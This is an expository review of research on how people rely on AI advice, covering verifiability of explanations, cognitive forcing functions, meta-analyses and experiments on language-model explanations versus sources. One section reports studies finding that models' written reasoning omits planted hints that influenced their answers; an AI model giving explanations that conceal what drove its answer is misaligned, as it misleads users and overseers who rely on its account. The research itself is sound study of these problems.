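*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It compares this to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection. Similarly, following a drawn route through a maze is much quicker than finding one.

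On this view, whether people can check an explanation of a single decision matters much more than whether it describes the model's actual reasoning. A justification produced after the decision is enough if people can check it. Even the full list of weights in a large linear model won't help people who have no way to check it. So an intelligible model may be no better than a black box for catching a single wrong decision, even if it is much better for finding systematic errors. Fok and Weld apply their argument only to individual decisions and accept that accurate explanations may help developers debug a model.

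The same kind of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review in which an AI has highlighted praise for the special effects, but which ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, a person has to read the rest of the review, as she would have done without the AI. The highlights in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues had the same weakness.

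A careful reader of an LSAT argument, by contrast, can in principle follow each step and find the flaw. But this may take as much thought as answering the question, and the researchers had also written arguments supporting the wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues analysed comments from participants who saw explanations, and found that 42% of these participants mentioned using the explanations in some way, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

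The mazes support Fok and Weld's argument only if we consider how much work checking takes. Written directions describe the same route as a drawn line and give the same proof, yet they didn't reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. The argument is also limited on easy mazes, where the drawn route proves the answer but saves people little work.

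A legal route drawn through the maze proves that an exit is reachable, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because there may be another way. In the experiments, a route through a wall always meant that the exit was wrong, so people could safely treat it as proof. Fok and Weld add that if the question were which of three exits is closest, one route would be of little use, and people would need to see the shortest route to each.

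To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only 5 of these, and in all 5, people with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining 3 they did, but they also did so without explanations. This pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. In several of the 21, the AI was also far more accurate than the people, which makes it hard for people with the AI to beat the AI alone, whatever the explanation. A better test would have people who don't know the results rate how easily each explanation can be checked.

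If Fok and Weld are right, people have little hope of verifying an AI's answer in many important decisions. For example, nobody can prove at the time of the decision that a defendant will reoffend or that a patient will return to hospital. An explanation can still reveal a bad reason, as when a heat map highlights an area outside the lungs. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons and is sometimes right for bad ones.

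### Knowing enough to object

Whether people recognise a bad reason depends on what they already know. Fok and Weld discuss a framework by Chen and colleagues (not the team that studied missing heart rates), in which explanations help by interacting with people's intuitions, meaning their knowledge about the task, such as where the prostate lies in a scan or that a dark area may be a tumour. If an explanation conflicts with that knowledge, it may reveal an error in the model. It may also teach people something they can use in later decisions.

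This describes the doctors' objection to the asthma rule well. But a conflict with intuition is only a reason to look further, since the person may be the one who is wrong. Fok and Weld say that explanations meant to work through people's intuitions have not produced complementary performance on most tasks. They add that people tend to take an explanation that agrees with their intuitions as confirmation, and often explain away one that doesn't.

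Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and an AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. By that standard, accepting the prediction was appropriate for one applicant and overreliance for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person deciding followed her own judgment or the AI's according to which was more likely to be right, given what she knew. This is fairer to her but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate those chances for each case. For mazes, the two standards lead to nearly the same judgments, because anyone willing to make the effort can find out whether the advice is right.

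### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip explanations to save effort, designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these:

- giving an answer first, then seeing the AI's advice and having the chance to change it
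- waiting 30 seconds for the advice
- seeing the advice only after clicking a button to ask for it

Their 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each suggested replacement. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the picture. The table combines the three forcing functions, which didn't differ significantly from one another, and compares them with explanations that appeared immediately.

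| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picks the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picks the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Gets both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Gets both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the first choice from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). For the full decision, the fall from 30% to 26% was not significant. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people with forcing answered correctly more often, but still did much worse than people with no AI.

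Forcing didn't improve overall performance. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures for all meals imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and about 67% with it. These estimates are rough because the published averages are adjusted. Forcing seems to have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

Everyone who received advice also received explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether forcing made people use the explanations. People who answer first may instead become more attached to their own answer. In the apartment-price experiments, too, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared when people priced the apartments first. Comparing forcing with and without explanations would show whether the explanations contribute anything.

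Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing. They also trusted and liked it less on average, though these differences were not significant. Participants who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so ratings were again a poor guide to how well people caught errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that people high in this trait benefited more from forcing, and worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence that the high group benefited more is weak. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, both significant gains. For the full decision, only the high group improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the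 low group went from 3% to 6%. But the difference between those two gains could plausibly be due to chance.

Without forcing, the high group picked the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group, who more often made some other mistake. The high group therefore had more room to improve on this measure, and enjoying mental effort evidently didn't protect people from overreliance. Only the high group's ratings fell significantly with forcing, from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 for trust and from 3.75 to 3.44 for preference.

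Forcing also takes time, and the 30-second wait would be a serious burden for someone with hundreds of cases to decide. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only when it is likely to improve the decision. That requires some way to predict which advice is doubtful. The AI's confidence is one option, but relying on it would do little about mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

### The pooled evidence

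Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. They used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

with a small correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to pool tasks with different scoring scales. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, the second figure would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

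People and AI together tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is to be expected, since people have to be more selective about overriding a more accurate AI. The tasks that Bansal and colleagues chose were therefore unusually favourable to complementary performance, because people and the AI were about equally good at them.

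Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis, so this is new evidence. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). In the much smaller set of results that included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

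AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The results also vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. For example, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). The experiments with reviews, mazes and meals all relied on online workers, so they may underestimate how much AI helps people in their own jobs.

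Explanations looked more useful in this analysis than in most of the individual experiments. People improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, because systems that give explanations may also differ in other ways, such as the task or the people using them. Explanations could also produce this gain just by making people accept more advice from an AI that is usually better than they are.

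## Checking a language model's answer against its own explanation

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually gives reasons for its answers even when nobody asks. These reasons are easier to read than a formula or a heat map, but they are less closely tied to the model's calculation. A shape function is part of its model's calculation, and a method such as SHAP computes its scores by running the model on chosen inputs. But a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. If the answer comes first, the explanation continues from it, and the model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

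To prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. It gave supporting arguments for both. Those arguments can't describe how the model reached the answers, because the researchers had supplied them. Yet nine of the 16 people they watched using ChatGPT thought its responses described at least roughly accurately how it had reached its answers.

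Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that did too. A common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of cases faithful and another 82.6%, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Models also mentioned hints in their reasoning but left them out of the answer that users see. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the hint reaches the model. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when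 asked whether Y is greater than X.

Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful explanation could still help people catch errors if they can check its claims. The experiments below test whether people do so.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues pre-registered their experiment and recruited 308 American adults online. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question came with a prepared response from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each person's eight responses covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The researchers didn't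 tell people how accurate Theta was or whether their own answers were right. The last column gives the average over right and wrong responses.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

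Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points, which by a rough calculation could be due to chance. With sources, the increase was 8.7 points, and together the two results are fairly convincing evidence that explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers. Sources alone were more useful, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

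People could hardly tell a good explanation from a bad one. When a response had no sources, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

The choice of questions probably inflated the acceptance of wrong answers. Even when they saw only the answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, presumably because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

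### Fact-checking since 2023

An earlier, smaller experiment found a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and judged roughly 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often the people in each group of 16 were right.

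| What people saw with the claim | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people scored 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. They were faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model was wrong, they did worse with its explanation than with no help. The overall scores don't show this because the model was usually right.

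In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B. The 162 participants checked facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation they were told came from a different AI.

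The paper's text doesn't give the share of errors caught, but it follows from the averages. If people accept a share $A$ of all answers, judge a share $J$ correctly and catch a share $c$ of the errors, then $A - J = 0.3(1-c) - 0.3c$, so

$$c = 0.5 - \frac{A-J}{0.6}.$$

| Support | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Judgements right | Errors caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
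| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but people with explanations caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). They did so even though the model sometimes ignored its instruction to justify a wrong answer and explained why the answer was wrong. The group with explanations couldn't open the article, so the experiment compares explanations with evidence and doesn't show what happens when people have both.

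In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants an AI's verdict on a claim and two documents they could open on the same screen. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. When the verdict was wrong, 39.5% used it when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when shown an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% when shown neither. These differences were not significant, so explanations need not increase overreliance when the evidence is easy to open. But explanations did reduce checking. People opened both documents 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% with an explanation. Participants could also easily avoid a doubtful verdict by choosing to do more research, an option that people who must decide immediately may not have.

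### Advice from photographs and specifications

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a pre-registered experiment, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations together with another kind of transparency, showing people how a model judges each type of input separately. GPT-5.1 judged whether each used car's asking price was reasonable or too high, once from the photographs alone, once from the specifications alone, and once from both. Participants received the judgement based on both as advice. The 240 participants, who had all bought or evaluated used cars, judged 16 cars each, and the advice was right for 12 of the 16. Half of the participants also saw the two separate judgements. Independently of that, half saw written explanations of the judgements they were shown.

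| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate judgements | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate judgements and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The overall score, which Mishra and colleagues use as their measure of appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% in the top row to 66.9% in the bottom row. Since 75% of the advice was right, the arithmetic is

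$$0.75 \times 67.8 + 0.25 \times 43.8 = 50.85 + 10.95 = 61.8,$$
$$0.75 \times 77.4 + 0.25 \times 35.4 = 58.05 + 8.85 = 66.9.$$

For every 100 cars, people accepted about seven more pieces of right advice and caught about two fewer errors. Average accuracy improved because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Accepting all the advice would have raised accuracy even more, to 75%. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed. They rejected wrong advice more often than right advice by 11.6 percentage points in the top row and 12.8 points in the bottom row.

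Explanations caused only part of this. Averaged over people with and without the separate judgements, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.515). Showing the separate judgements lowered rejection of wrong advice more, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040).

When a car's photographs and specifications led to the same judgement, showing people this agreement reduced their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them a conflict between the judgements made no difference. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

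The written explanations gave people little help when the photographs and specifications conflicted. Each separate explanation covered only one kind of evidence, and the researchers kept language that would reveal a disagreement out of the combined explanation. Explaining why the two conflicted might have worked better.

### What helps people catch the error

Sources help most when people read them, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because careful people were more likely to do so. The links were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't support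 their claims or don't exist. Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to encourage checking, since 64% of the participants in the study by Warren and colleagues opened both documents for every claim.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on the goal. By the figures from Kim and colleagues, adding one gives more right answers overall if the model's accuracy $a$ satisfies

$$79.9a + 23.1(1-a) > 73.4a + 31.8(1-a),$$

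which is true when $a$ is above about 57%. A good model easily passes that threshold. Yet at any level of accuracy, people would catch fewer of its errors, 23.1% instead of 31.8%. Someone whose job is to find the errors may be better off with the sources alone.

A contradiction inside an explanation can reveal an error without any outside source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, the explanation about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). But the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. When Si and colleagues asked people for their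 reasons, 40.7% of those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation pointed to a contradiction in it. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, but people accepted most of Theta's wrong answers even when the explanations had contradictions that were fairly easy to see.

In the fact-checking experiment, showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but made them less accurate when the model was right. For a model that is right 78% of the time, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with the one-sided explanation. The model can also invent facts to support the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins. The supporting argument repeated this, while the opposing argument correctly put him fifth, and a reader couldn't tell which was right without looking it up. People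 in this group also didn't see the model's verdict, so the benefit may have come partly from leaving it out.

In the small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, people who asked ChatGPT for further reasons, sources or doubts changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for linking a model's claims to evidence, also reviews other remedies and reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can work. It also reports that marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduces overreliance, but often takes more time and doesn't reliably improve appropriate reliance.

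### Do the results apply to newer models?

All these experiments used models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. This probably doesn't weaken the main finding much, because researchers mostly chose or wrote the wrong answers themselves. They measured how people respond to fluent text supporting a wrong answer, and a better model's mistakes are unlikely to be less fluent. Explanations made people more likely to accept advice in experiments with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although the increase for wrong advice was not always clear.

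The rates at which people catch errors are less likely to carry over to newer models, which may contradict themselves less often. That would remove one of the few clues that people noticed. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on simple tasks. When Irons and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B for 15 facts from the articles, all 15 were right, so they had to instruct it to write wrong ones. People who see very few errors may stop looking for them, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. A better experiment would use a current model's natural mistakes and have people check its answers over several weeks, some with explanations, some with sources and some with both.
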